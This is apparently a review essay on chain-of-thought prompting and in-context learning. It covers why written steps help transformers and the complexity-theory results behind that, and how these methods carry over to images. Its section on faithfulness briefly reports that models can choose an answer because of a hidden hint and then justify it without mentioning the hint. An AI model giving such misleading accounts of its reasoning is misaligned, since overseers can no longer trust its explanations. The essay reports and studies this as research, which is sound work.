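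The demonstrations for this task used lists of two and three words. On lists of four words, ordinary chain-of-thought prompting scored 84.2% and least-to-most prompting scored 94.0%. On lists of twelve, they scored 31.8% and 74.0%. The difference was even larger on SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. On test commands that required longer sequences, chain-of-thought prompting scored 16.2% and least-to-most prompting scored 99.7%.

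Both methods still write each solution from left to right without going back. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, let the model explore several partial solutions and drop the poor ones. They tested this on the Game of 24, where a player has to make 24 from four numbers with basic arithmetic. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. The procedure is as follows:

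1. The model proposes several possible first equations.
2. For each one, it judges whether the remaining numbers can "surely", "maybe" or "impossibly" reach 24.
3. A program keeps the five best candidates.
4. The model proposes the next equation for each of these, and the process repeats until all the numbers are used.

GPT-4 solved 4% of a set of hard Game of 24 puzzles with chain-of-thought prompting and 74% with Tree of Thoughts, a method that searches over partial solutions. About 60% of the ordinary chains had already failed after the first equation, so the model needed a way to abandon a bad start. Generating 100 chains per puzzle and counting it as solved if any of them was right raised the success rate to only 49%.

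In *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022), the model writes its steps as Python code, and a Python interpreter does the calculations. This removes arithmetic slips, which add up quickly. A model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has only about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of getting 50 in a row right. With OpenAI's Codex, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 71.6% on GSM8K and from 40.4% to 64.5% on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports with large numbers. GPT-4 gained less on GSM8K, where it already scored 92.0% with a chain of thought, but improved from 58.2% to 74.0% on FinQA.

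### Why steps help: more serial computation

The best-developed explanation is that a transformer can do only a limited number of sequential steps to predict one token, because it has a fixed number of layers. All positions in a layer update at the same time, so a longer prompt allows more parallel work but adds no layers. If each stage of a calculation needs the result of the previous one, answering directly can require more layers than the model has.

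Writing out steps lets the model get around this limit. The result from the top layer becomes a token, which enters the bottom layer on the next pass. T tokens therefore allow T passes in a row. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call this an increase in the model's "effective depth".

Consider five cups in a row that hold the objects A, B, C, D and E. The prompt lists n swaps, and the model has to give the final order. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, a 2026 study of how models learn such procedures, uses a task of this kind in which the model writes out the full arrangement after every swap:

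```
Start:               A B C D E
Swap cups 1 and 2:   B A C D E
Swap cups 2 and 5:   B E C D A
Swap cups 1 and 3:   C E B D A
```

Each new line depends only on the previous line and one swap. The work per line doesn't grow with n, so a small transformer can handle any number of swaps if it writes one line for each. According to *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), one or two layers are enough.

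To answer directly, the model has to combine all n swaps in a single pass. It can combine the first swap with the second while it combines the third with the fourth, and then combine the two results. Eight swaps take three rounds of this and 1,000 swaps take ten, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That is far fewer steps than combining one swap at a time, but the number of rounds still grows with n, while the number of layers stays the same.

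With three or four cups, a mathematical shortcut makes a fixed number of layers sufficient. With five, such a shortcut almost certainly doesn't exist. The argument uses two classes of problems from complexity theory:

- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve, where some gates can take a majority vote over many inputs. A single pass of a transformer falls in this class under realistic limits on numerical precision.
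- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. The five-cup problem is among the hardest in this class.

If a transformer of fixed depth could solve the five-cup problem directly for every n, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Complexity theorists widely believe that the two classes differ, but this is unproven, and most results on this subject depend on it.

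Feng and colleagues proved similar results for school mathematics. If the two classes differ, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can directly evaluate every arithmetic expression or solve every system of linear equations. A transformer that writes out steps can do the first with five layers and the second with four. The proofs use arithmetic modulo a prime number to keep the numbers simple. The researchers also trained small transformers on these two tasks and two others. Models that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while those that wrote steps learned the tasks and could also solve longer problems than they had seen in training.

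The number of steps determines how much the model gains. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out for an input of length n:

| Number of steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to n | Any problem that requires tracking a fixed set of states, including the five cups |
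| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A long serial problem therefore needs a chain that grows with the input, rather than a few remarks before the answer. The positive results assume small changes to the standard transformer design. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) also proved, in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, that a transformer of fixed depth with T steps can do anything that a circuit with T gates can do. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on its steps can simulate any computer program.

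Li and colleagues also tested whether steps help on tasks where, in theory, they should. Their small transformers could learn modular addition without steps, since it can be solved in parallel. Rearranging five items, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits required either many layers or a chain of thought.

These theorems describe what some transformer could do with ideal weights. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about any transformer, however it was trained. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that a circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. If someone deletes the chain, or replaces it with text that doesn't depend on what the chain contained, the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. In one experiment, the answer was one of the 60 rearrangements of five items that an even number of swaps can produce. Four-layer transformers solved problems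 of every length with a chain, but their accuracy fell to chance (one in 60) when the researchers erased it. Models trained without a chain solved short problems but failed on long ones, although models with more layers could solve longer problems before failing.

The serial explanation doesn't account for every gain. One of Kojima and colleagues' tasks was to track only three shuffled objects, which a transformer can in principle do in a single pass. Yet text-davinci-002 scored 31.3% when answering directly, about the same as guessing, and 52.4% when writing out steps. Presumably the model had not learned the single-pass method, and the step-by-step procedure was easier for it.

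### Linking facts, filler tokens and imitation

Writing out steps can also help a model connect facts that rarely appear together in its training text. Suppose many documents mention that a composer was born in Bonn and many others that Bonn is in Germany, but very few mention the composer and Germany together. Writing "Bonn" first lets the model use two familiar connections instead of an unfamiliar one. Prystawski, Li and Goodman proposed a theory of this type. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) summarises it as a path through related pieces of information between the question and the answer. The same paper notes that models explore few alternative paths and tend to follow their existing biases.

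Wei and colleagues tested both accounts with filler tokens. If extra computation time were all that mattered, a row of meaningless dots might work as well as written steps. They had models write as many dots as there were characters in the equation needed for the problem. With the dots, LaMDA scored 6.4% on GSM8K, about the same as with direct answering.

Both accounts predict this result. Dots don't state the fact that connects the question to the answer. They also don't add serial computation, because no dot carries the result of an earlier calculation, and the longest path from question to answer still passes through the same number of layers. They do add parallel computation. He and colleagues cite earlier studies in which filler and pause tokens reproduced some of the gains from a chain of thought. This is compatible with their theorem, since filler can bring a model closer to a task's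 ceiling but not above it.

Wei and colleagues tested demonstrations that put the reasoning after the answer, and took the result as evidence that steps do more than activate relevant knowledge. This conclusion is too strong. In that test, any facts the model recalled about the question came after its answer, so they could not have helped. The test shows only that the reasoning in the demonstrations was not enough on its own. Steps may still work partly by bringing useful facts into the context before the answer.

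A more sceptical account is that the model only imitates the appearance of reasoning. *CoT is Not True Reasoning, It Is Just a Tight Constraint* (2025), a theoretical position paper, describes chain of thought as "constrained imitation" of patterns from training and predicts that it will generalise poorly. Some evidence supports this view. Li and colleagues cite studies in which demonstrations with incorrect steps still helped, much as random labels did in the experiments by Min and colleagues. The poor results on twelve-word lists are also consistent with it. But a model can imitate and compute at the same time. A model that has learned to copy the layout of the cup example still has to work out each new arrangement to answer correctly.

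### Where steps help

The two mechanisms suggest that steps should help most when a problem requires several dependent operations or several facts, and least when the answer is a single fact or operation. The results for the largest PaLM model, in per cent, mostly follow this pattern:

| Task | Direct answering | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic with several operations) | 42.2 | 94.7 |
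| SingleOp (arithmetic with one operation) | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Date Understanding (working out a date) | 49.0 | 65.3 |
| Sports Understanding (judging whether a sentence is plausible) | 80.5 | 95.4 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions that combine facts) | 68.6 | 77.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 78.1 | 79.9 |

SingleOp left little room for improvement, so it is weak evidence by itself. The sports task is more informative. In one example, the model has to judge whether a certain footballer could have caught a pass in the NFC championship. It writes that he plays soccer and that the NFC championship is in American football, then answers that this is implausible. This takes very little serial computation, so the 15-point gain probably comes from linking the two facts.

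Writing out steps sometimes lowers accuracy on tasks that depend mainly on knowledge. On CommonsenseQA, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 73.5% with Wei and colleagues' demonstrations, and text-davinci-002's fell from 68.8% to 64.6% with Kojima and colleagues' instruction. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Sprague and colleagues found that the gains from chain of thought came mostly from mathematics and symbolic tasks.

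### From prompting to reasoning models

A prompt can only draw on the kinds of steps a model already knows how to write, but training can change those steps. Nye and colleagues trained their models to copy correct working, whereas most reasoning models learn from chains they generate themselves. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several chains for each problem. A reward, usually for a correct final answer, then determines which chains become more likely.

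A model that already writes out its steps gains much less from an instruction like "Let's think step by step". *From Harm to Help* found that demonstrations can even lower such a model's accuracy.

The chain itself remains essential. He and colleagues erased the chains of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights and had them answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points on MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of mathematics problems. When the researchers kept only the beginning of a chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. Without a chain, the models again did no better than guessing on the problem of rearranging five items, posed in words. A chain of limited length helped less as the problem got longer, as the theory predicts.

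The large losses on mathematics problems may partly reflect an unfamiliar situation, because reasoning models rarely have to answer without a chain during training. Nobody knows the ceiling of MATH-500 or AIME, and a model trained to answer directly might do better on them. But if a task's ceiling is low, the theorem implies that no amount of reinforcement learning can train a network to do all the work without a chain.

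### Whether the steps reflect the computation behind the answer

A chain of thought is easier to read than the network's internal vectors because it is already in ordinary language. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the steps "pre-interpreted" and considers whether they could serve as a log of a system's thoughts. It concludes that making them faithful (so that they give the real reasons for the model's answer) and complete is a difficult research problem.

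In early work, Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's chains that had led to correct answers on GSM8K and found sound reasoning in at least 48. Among 50 chains with wrong answers, 46% were right except for a small mistake, such as a calculation error or a missing step. But a correct number is hard to reach by accident, and the researchers warned that a model can more easily get a multiple-choice or yes/no question right for the wrong reasons. A sound written chain also doesn't prove that the model used that reasoning to reach its answer.

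Later studies found that chains of thought often left out the true reasons for an answer (Turpin and colleagues, 2023, and a 2025 study, both cited by He and colleagues). For example, a model could choose an option because of a hint in the question and then argue for it without mentioning the hint.

The experiments with erased chains show that answers depend heavily on what the model has written, which seems to point the other way, but an answer can depend on a chain without following its argument. When He and colleagues shuffled the sentences in the chains of reasoning models, accuracy stayed the same. Shuffling the individual tokens did as much damage as erasing the chain. Shuffled sentences no longer form an ordered argument, but they can still contain the result, and the model can find it there. The order mattered while the model was writing the chain, because each sentence could use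 the ones before it, but that work was done by the time the model gave its final answer.

How much a chain reveals therefore depends partly on the task. When a problem requires more serial computation than one pass allows, the model has to carry intermediate results in the written tokens. In the five-cup problem, a model that gets long sequences right must have recorded something equivalent to the arrangement along the way. He and colleagues point out that this record need not be readable to people, and the calculation within each step remains hidden in any case. If a single pass is enough to find the answer, the model may have settled on it before writing the first step, and the chain can be a justification for an answer it already had.

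## Why both methods were built on text

In the experiments so far, text served as the input, the intermediate steps and the answer that the researchers graded. The input consisted of demonstrations and questions in words, numbers or code. "Designed for text" can refer to any of these three roles, and a method may depend on text in one but not another. For example, if a user gives a current model a photograph of a restaurant bill and the model works out each person's share in writing, the input is a picture, but the steps and the answer are still text.

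### What the founding papers considered

Brown and colleagues specified all of GPT-3's tasks "purely via text interaction", the only kind of input the model accepted. They defended their choice of a model that predicts from left to right, but not the choice to use only text. Many language models of the time also used the words after a gap to fill it in. They preferred a left-to-right model because it makes it simple to generate text and compute probabilities, and accepted that it might do worse on tasks such as comparing two passages.

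In their discussion of limitations, Brown and colleagues wrote that language models lack a lot of context about the world because they have no contact with video or physical interaction. GPT-3 seemed to have particular trouble with questions about everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. Brown and colleagues listed adding images among the promising next steps, to provide "grounding and a better model of the world".

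In the paper that named chain-of-thought prompting, Wei and colleagues defined a chain of thought as "a series of intermediate natural language reasoning steps". They contrasted this with the formal language that earlier systems had used for their steps, and tested a version of that approach by having the model write only an equation before its answer. This didn't help much on GSM8K, but it did help on problems with one or two steps, where the equation follows easily from the question. They expected chain-of-thought prompting to apply, at least in principle, to "any task that humans can solve via language", which leaves out tasks that people solve by drawing.

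Nye and colleagues wanted their scratchpads to work with existing transformers, so they changed the task and left the architecture alone. Producing the intermediate steps as pictures instead of text would have required a new kind of model.

None of these researchers reported weighing pictures against text and finding them worse. Text was what their models could handle. It may still have been the better medium, and there are five reasons to think so:

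1. The models that first showed these abilities accepted only text.
2. A text model can read back what it writes.
3. Text on the web already contains lists of examples and worked solutions.
4. People can easily write and grade text.
5. Words can express any reasoning step.

### Pixels and the size of the context window

OpenAI was also training transformers on images in 2020. *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (Chen, Radford and colleagues, 2020) introduced Image GPT, whose largest version was almost identical to GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. It had 48 layers and 1.4 billion weights, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Five of the paper's seven authors also worked on GPT-3. Image GPT read each image as one long row of pixels and predicted every pixel from those before it, as a language model predicts words. A transformer could therefore model images without being specially designed for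 them.

The obstacle was length. A common image size in computer vision is 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel:

- 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values in one image
- 150,528 / 2,048 = 73.5, so the image would fill GPT-3's context window more than 73 times

Memory was a bigger problem, because attention compares positions in pairs and the number of pairs grows with the square of the sequence length. GPT-2's window held 1,024 tokens. The image is 147 times as long, so its attention scores would take about 21,600 (147²) times as much memory. According to Chen and colleagues, not even one layer would have fitted on a graphics processor.

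They therefore shrank the images to as little as 32 by 32 pixels, the size below which people quickly become worse at recognising pictures. They also replaced the three colour values of each pixel with one entry from a palette of 512 colours, so a 32 by 32 image became 1,024 tokens. GPT-3's window would have held exactly two of these images, one as a demonstration and one as the query, with no room for the demonstration's label. For some experiments, a small separate network compressed images of 192 by 192 pixels into 2,304 codes each, too many for even one image to fit in GPT-3's window. The same window could usually hold dozens of text demonstrations.

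Image GPT also had no words in its vocabulary, so nobody could ask it a question or get a label from it. Chen and colleagues tested whether its internal vectors contained useful information by training a simple classifier on them while the network's weights stayed fixed, a technique called linear probing. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, this reached 96.3% accuracy, and fine-tuning the whole network reached 99.0%. Unlike in-context learning, both procedures train weights on labelled examples.

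In the probes, the most useful vectors came from the middle of the network, and using the last layer instead lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.4 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the early layers build up a general picture of the image and the later ones use it to guess the next pixel. A language model's next token can itself be the answer to a question, such as "Peru", whereas Image GPT's was always a colour.

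Image encoders have since solved the length problem for input. With LLaVA-1.5's patches of 14 by 14 pixels, the 224-pixel image becomes 256 image tokens. At that rate, GPT-6 Astra's 922,000 input tokens would hold about 3,600 images, although OpenAI may count image tokens differently. For input, then, the first reason reflected only the technology of the time. Output is different because most vision-language models can read image tokens but cannot produce them.

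### Reading back what the model has written

A chain of thought works because each step becomes input for the next. In most vision-language models, the text grows with every token, but the encoded image stays the same. In the alternative that Su and colleagues call "thinking with images", the next step zₜ can be either text or a picture:

zₜ ~ P(· | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁, I, Q), where zₜ is a piece of text or an image

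Here Q is the question, I is the original image, and P is the distribution from which the model draws the step. An intermediate picture can come from an outside tool, code that the model writes, or the model itself, and all later steps can use it.

This loop requires only that a model can take its own output as input, so the output doesn't have to be words. Text models do this automatically because they read and write the same vocabulary. Image GPT did it with pixels, each of which became part of the context for the next. Most vision-language models can't do it with images, but "unified" models, which both read and generate images, can. According to *Oddin* (2026), these models can reason over images and generate new ones within a single context.

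Reasoning is still much slower when a model has to generate pictures and read them back. The model in *Visual-OPSD* (2026) makes each intermediate picture by removing noise in 50 successive steps. It took 142.8 seconds per problem with these pictures and 10.0 seconds without them.

Text may also limit the damage from small errors, because a written result is a definite token, while a generated picture can be slightly wrong in many places at once. Su and colleagues argue that mistakes in visual steps are unusually harmful because the model uses them as evidence. In their example, a model zooms in to identify what a product is made of but selects the wooden table underneath, and may then give a coherent analysis of the wood. The difference from text is smaller than they suggest, because a wrong number in a written chain also becomes a premise for every later step. Some models also build pictures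 from a fixed list of codes, so discrete tokens aren't unique to text.

The second reason still holds for most models in use. Yu, Jing and colleagues (2026) write in *Can image generation help visual reasoning?* that vision-language models "think almost entirely in words". They found that giving the models a generated picture to reason with lowered accuracy by an average of 3.7 points across 13 pairings of a model with an image generator.

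### Demonstrations in the training data

Web pages contain many sequences that resemble few-shot prompts, such as lists of countries with their capitals, phrase books and exam papers with solutions. To predict such a page well, a model has to pick up the pattern from the first few entries. Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 became able to learn from prompts in this way, because a single stretch of training text sometimes repeats the same small task. Photographs are rarely arranged in such sequences. If in-context learning needs such data, it may depend on language itself, or only on statistical properties that language happens to have.

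Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, separated the two possibilities by training transformers without any language. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Every training sequence had the same form:

1. Eight images of characters, each followed by a number as its label
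2. A ninth image, whose label the network had to predict

Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could succeed either by memorising the labels in its weights or by finding the same character among the eight examples and copying its label. To find out which it did, Chan and colleagues tested it on characters it had never seen. They randomly labelled one new character 0 and another 1, and put four images of each in the context. Memorised labels were useless in this test, so only a network that used the context could do better than 50%.

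Whether the transformers learned to do this depended on the statistics of the training data:

| Property of the training data | What the researchers changed | Effect on in-context learning |
|---|---|---|
| Burstiness (the same items appear close together) | How many sequences showed the query's character three times among the examples | More bursty sequences improved it |
| Number of characters | From 100 to 1,600, then to 12,800 with rotated and mirrored copies | More characters improved it |
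| Changing meanings | How many different labels a character could have across sequences | More labels improved it |
| Variation within a character | Identical images, noisy copies or drawings by 20 people | More variation generally improved it |

These changes affect which of the two strategies works better. With 1,600 characters to learn, a network sees each one only rarely, so it memorises their labels slowly. If the same character also tends to appear several times in a sequence (burstiness), looking up its label in the context works well from the start. In-context learning needed both burstiness and a large number of rare characters. In most of the experiments, the better a network became at using the context, the worse it was at remembering labels.

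Large language models can do both, and Chan and colleagues found a property of language that may explain this. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law:

p(x) ∝ 1 / x^α

Here x is a word's rank, with 1 for the most common word, and α determines how unequal the frequencies are. If α is 0, all words are equally common. If α is 1, the most common word appears 100 times as often as the hundredth. When the researchers gave the characters frequencies with α near 1, the networks memorised the common characters and still learned new ones from the context. In natural languages, α is also about 1.

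The network's design also mattered. Older recurrent networks, including LSTMs, never did better than chance on the new characters, even with the same training data and number of weights. This can't be a general limit of LSTMs, because Xie and colleagues had earlier found in-context learning in LSTMs trained on artificial text.

Chan and colleagues' results show that the examples in a prompt don't have to be language, but not that ordinary collections of photographs would produce the same ability. The researchers arranged every training sequence as pairs of images and labels, and a separate part of the network turned each image of a character into a single vector before passing it to the transformer. Text on the web already has roughly the right statistics, while someone has to arrange images this way on purpose.

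DNA provides a test with data that nobody arranged. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) studied Evo2, a large model trained mainly to predict the next letter in DNA sequences. Their prompts paired strings of eight binary digits with the results of a hidden rule, such as reversing the string. They wrote 0 and 1 as two randomly chosen DNA letters and tested 100 rules. With one demonstration, Evo2 did worse than a program that always guesses the most common answer. Its accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, as did that of Qwen3, a family of language models.

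DNA is not human language, but it is a sequence of symbols from a small alphabet. Breslow and colleagues consider the evidence for images weak. They argue that Flamingo and similar models learn from image demonstrations only because their developers trained them on prompts containing such demonstrations. They know of one claim that the ability arose without such training in a purely visual model. That model's prompts were long runs of consecutive frames, so it could do well just by predicting the next frame.

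Text may also have an advantage simply because it comes first in training. In *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on two kinds of artificial vectors that stood in for two types of data, such as text and images. When they trained a network on 8,192 classes of one type and then added the other, just 256 classes of the second type were enough for good in-context learning with both. In networks that learned both types together from the start, the pattern reversed, and the diversity of the second type mattered more. Huang and colleagues attributed this to its position directly before the label in each example. When the types were learned one after the other, then, the first had the advantage, whatever it stood for. Vision-language models usually start from a trained language model, so images come second.

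The third reason is therefore only partly about language. In-context learning needs sequences with suitable statistics, and text was the largest ready-made supply. An image model can learn the skill from sequences researchers construct, or inherit much of it from a language model. Worked solutions in pictures are harder to obtain because they must show how a drawing changes from one step to the next.

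### Writing and grading the steps

Wei and colleagues chose prompting partly to save labour. Fine-tuning a model to reason would have required a large set of written solutions, which take much more work to produce than plain answers. A chain-of-thought prompt needed only eight solutions, which the researchers could write themselves. A program could then check the final number in the model's answer.

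The same work takes much longer with pictures. *When Visualizing is the First Step to Reasoning* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MIRA, a benchmark of 546 problems that people would typically solve with a sketch. Each problem comes with handmade pictures of the intermediate steps, 936 in total. The researchers provided them because they believed current models could not reliably draw and use such pictures themselves. Reviewers also checked that every problem had exactly one correct answer.

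MIRA also shows the limits of this argument, since its final answers are text. A program looks for the answer in a marked field, then searches for common phrases, and a language model judges only the remaining cases. Problems with visual steps can therefore be almost as easy to grade as ordinary ones if the grader ignores the steps. Scripts can also generate some visual puzzles, and Zhou and colleagues made part of the benchmark this way.

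Text is also harder to grade than it may seem. Nye and colleagues gave a model three demonstrations of how to trace a short Python program line by line. The model was supposed to put the result in a variable called "output" but kept using the name "v0" from the program, so a strict grader would have given it about zero. When the researchers checked the value of "v0" instead, the model scored 26.5%, compared with 11% when it answered directly.

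Convenience helps explain why researchers began with arithmetic and word puzzles, since tasks with short written answers are easy to collect. It is a weaker reason to expect a method to work only on those tasks. But starting with them may have made text look more sufficient than it is, because many of them also have solutions that are easy to put into words.

### What words can carry

In principle, words can express any visual step. A model could write out all 150,528 values of a 224×224 color image as numbers, and a transformer with no limit on its steps can simulate any computer program. In practice, how well this works depends on how long the description has to be and whether the model has learned to reason with it.

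In *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that words fall short on both points. Descriptions are often ambiguous and leave out details of position and movement that a picture shows directly. Models may also lack the relevant knowledge in verbal form, because people acquire much of it by looking. In the paper's example, a person can sketch the approximate path of a thrown object without calculating anything. Wu and colleagues expect pictures to help most on physical and spatial tasks.

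Zhou and colleagues call language an "awkward and lossy medium" for such steps. One of their examples is a die that rolls across a board, where the task is to add up the numbers that end up face down. But text handles this problem quite well. Opposite faces of a standard die add up to seven, so three numbers describe its position completely:

```
Start:        top 1, north 2, east 3
Roll north:   top 5, north 1, east 3   (2 is face down)
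Roll east:    top 4, north 1, east 5   (3 is face down)
```

The sum is 5, and the description leaves nothing out. A model may still fail by misreading the die or the path in the original image, but that error comes before the first step. A later drawing would help only if it made the model look at the original image again.

Wu and colleagues also found that adding pictures to the chain of thought gave no clear advantage on mazes or on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. A few coordinates are enough to describe the state of either puzzle.

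Text works less well for shapes that have no short description. Suppose someone asks which of four torn pieces of paper fits a given edge. A model could describe each edge as a list of several hundred coordinates, but comparing the lists would be slow and sensitive to small errors. A short phrase like "jagged, with a notch near the top" might fit all four pieces.

Geometry falls somewhere in between. Su and colleagues describe a problem that becomes easy once the solver draws an extra line, because the drawing then shows a right angle or two matching triangles. A written proof can add the same line with "join B to D" without losing any information, but the model still has to work out what a person would see at once in the drawing.

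The equation experiment by Wei and colleagues shows that this problem also exists within text. An equation can express everything needed to solve a typical GSM8K problem, yet prompting for equations alone helped little, probably because the model could not get from the story to the equation in one step. A good medium must be able to express the step, and the model must be able to produce it. Pictures may express shapes and positions better than words do, but most models can currently produce steps better in words than in pictures.

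### What still binds in 2026

The reasons for using text as *input* mostly no longer apply. Encoders and longer context windows solved the problem of length, and Chan and colleagues showed that demonstrations can be images if the training data has the right structure. The main remaining obstacle is getting enough of that data.

Most of the remaining constraints affect the use of pictures as reasoning steps. Few models can draw a picture and read it back, the pictures are slow to make, and there are few worked solutions of this kind to learn from. Better models and more data could change all of this. A more lasting constraint is that some things, such as the shape of a torn edge, take many words to describe however good the model is. This affects only some tasks, and doesn't affect arithmetic.

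The *output* is text largely because of what people ask for. Many questions about images have short written answers, which are also the easiest to grade. A task that asks for an edited photograph or a diagram needs a model that can produce images.

### Three senses of transfer

The reasons for using text depend on the role it plays, so a method may carry over to images in one respect but not in another. Each of the three senses of transfer therefore needs its own evidence.

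*Format* transfers if the model can use the same kind of prompt or chain when it contains images. In in-context learning, this means some of the demonstration inputs xᵢ are images. In chain-of-thought prompting, it means the question contains an image or some of the steps zᵢ are images. One working example is enough to show that format transfers.

*Gain* transfers if the method also improves accuracy on images:

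gain = accuracy with the method − accuracy without it

Testing whether either method helps with images requires comparing the same model's accuracy with and without the method on the same image questions. The baseline for in-context learning is a zero-shot prompt, and for chain of thought it is direct answering. A model can handle a method's format with images without becoming more accurate. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the models accepted generated pictures without difficulty, but their average accuracy fell.

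*Mechanism* transfers if the method works on images for the same reason as on text. Researchers can test this by interfering with the suspected cause and checking whether the gain disappears for both text and images. Huang and colleagues partly tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model. Its induction heads were largely the same as those in the language model it was built on, and disabling them reduced its accuracy at in-context learning.

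Induction heads can match two images only if the encoder represents them in a usable way, so a shared mechanism doesn't guarantee a gain. In Huang and colleagues' artificial experiments, in-context learning got worse when the second type of data had longer vectors and only a simple projector to translate them, but it improved considerably when a pretrained encoder was added.

A model's score can also improve for a different reason than researchers expect. If demonstrations with photographs raise the score, they may have taught the model to recognise a new kind of object, or only shown it that the answer should be a single word. Replacing the photographs with unrelated ones would help to distinguish these explanations.

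## In-context learning when the examples contain images

A prompt with image demonstrations can follow the same pattern as a few-shot text prompt, except that each input consists of an image and usually a question about it. The model has to accept several images in one prompt, and the earlier ones have to affect how it answers the last question. Researchers quickly got models to accept several images, but they still disagree about whether the earlier ones affect the answer.

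### Frozen and Flamingo

Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, built an early system of this kind, called Frozen. They left a language model with 7 billion weights unchanged and trained only an image encoder, which turned each picture into two vectors the size of word embeddings. They trained the encoder on about three million captioned images, adjusting it so that the two vectors helped the language model predict each caption.

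Each training example contained only one image, but Frozen could use prompts with several. On VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about photographs, its accuracy rose from 29.5% with no demonstrations to 35.7% with one and 38.2% with four. Accuracy with four demonstrations was only 29.2% when the researchers also fine-tuned the language model on the captions, and zero when they trained the whole system from scratch. They concluded that Frozen's ability to use demonstrations came from the language model.

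The pictures contributed little to the gain, however. With four demonstrations, a version of Frozen given only black images improved by 7.1 points, from 26.2% to 33.3%, while the version given the actual images improved by 8.7. Most of the benefit probably came from the wording of the questions and answers.

Tsimpoukelli and colleagues therefore also ran a test that requires the images. They made up names, such as "dax" and "blicket", for two categories of object, showed Frozen some labelled images of each, and asked it to name a new image. Frozen learned the names only weakly, scoring 53.4% with one image per category and 58.9% with five, where guessing would give 50%. It scored below 50% when it couldn't see the images. With five categories, where guessing would give 20%, its best score was 22.3%.

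DeepMind's *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) was much stronger. Its training data included 43 million web pages with the pictures in their original places among the text, a format called interleaved data. A page about dog breeds, for instance, may alternate photographs and descriptions, much like a few-shot prompt. Each training passage had at most five images, but the trained model could use 32 demonstrations.

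To find out how much the web pages mattered, the researchers trained a 3-billion-weight version of Flamingo without them. They tested it with four demonstrations on five benchmarks and scored it as a percentage of the best earlier result on each. The average fell from 70.7% to 53.4%. Leaving out the ordinary image–caption pairs instead lowered it to 60.9%. Without the web pages, accuracy on VQAv2 fell by only 3 points, while the score for captions on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, fell from 86.5 to 54.1.

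The largest Flamingo, with 80 billion weights, had these scores:

| Benchmark | 0 demonstrations | 4 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (questions about photographs) | 56.3 | 63.1 | 67.6 |
| OK-VQA (questions that need outside knowledge) | 50.6 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
| VizWiz (questions from blind people about their own photographs) | 31.6 | 39.6 | 49.8 |
| TextVQA (questions about text in images) | 35.0 | 36.5 | 37.9 |
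| COCO (captions) | 84.3 | 103.2 | 113.8 |

The caption score, CIDEr, measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. With 32 demonstrations, Flamingo beat the best fine-tuned models on six of 16 benchmarks.

The prompts in the zero-demonstration column actually contained two examples from the task without their pictures, so the model already had some information about the form of the answer. The next column adds pictures but also doubles the number of examples, so the difference between the two columns doesn't isolate the effect of the pictures.

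Dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025), in *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, compared seven models with 4 to 9 billion weights on captioning. Models trained on interleaved data generally improved with more demonstrations or stayed stable. Those trained only on single image–text pairs got worse, and LLaVA-1.5 scored zero with eight or more demonstrations. Prompt length may have contributed, since eight demonstrations and a query contain nine images, which LLaVA-1.5 turns into 5,184 image tokens, whereas its training examples had one image each.

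### Prompts made only of pictures

In these systems the answer is still text. Bar, Gandelsman and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Prompting via Image Inpainting*, removed text altogether by turning the prompt into a single picture with a hole in it. To ask for the outline of a horse, a user would arrange four squares:

1. The top left square contains a photograph of another horse.
2. The top right square contains the answer for that photograph, a mask with the horse in one colour and the background in another.
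3. The bottom left square contains the new photograph.
4. The bottom right square is empty, and the model fills it in.

The model cuts the whole grid into patches. For each patch in the hole, it picks the most probable entry from a fixed list of visual codes:

ẑᵢ = argmax over zᵢ of p_θ(zᵢ | x, m)

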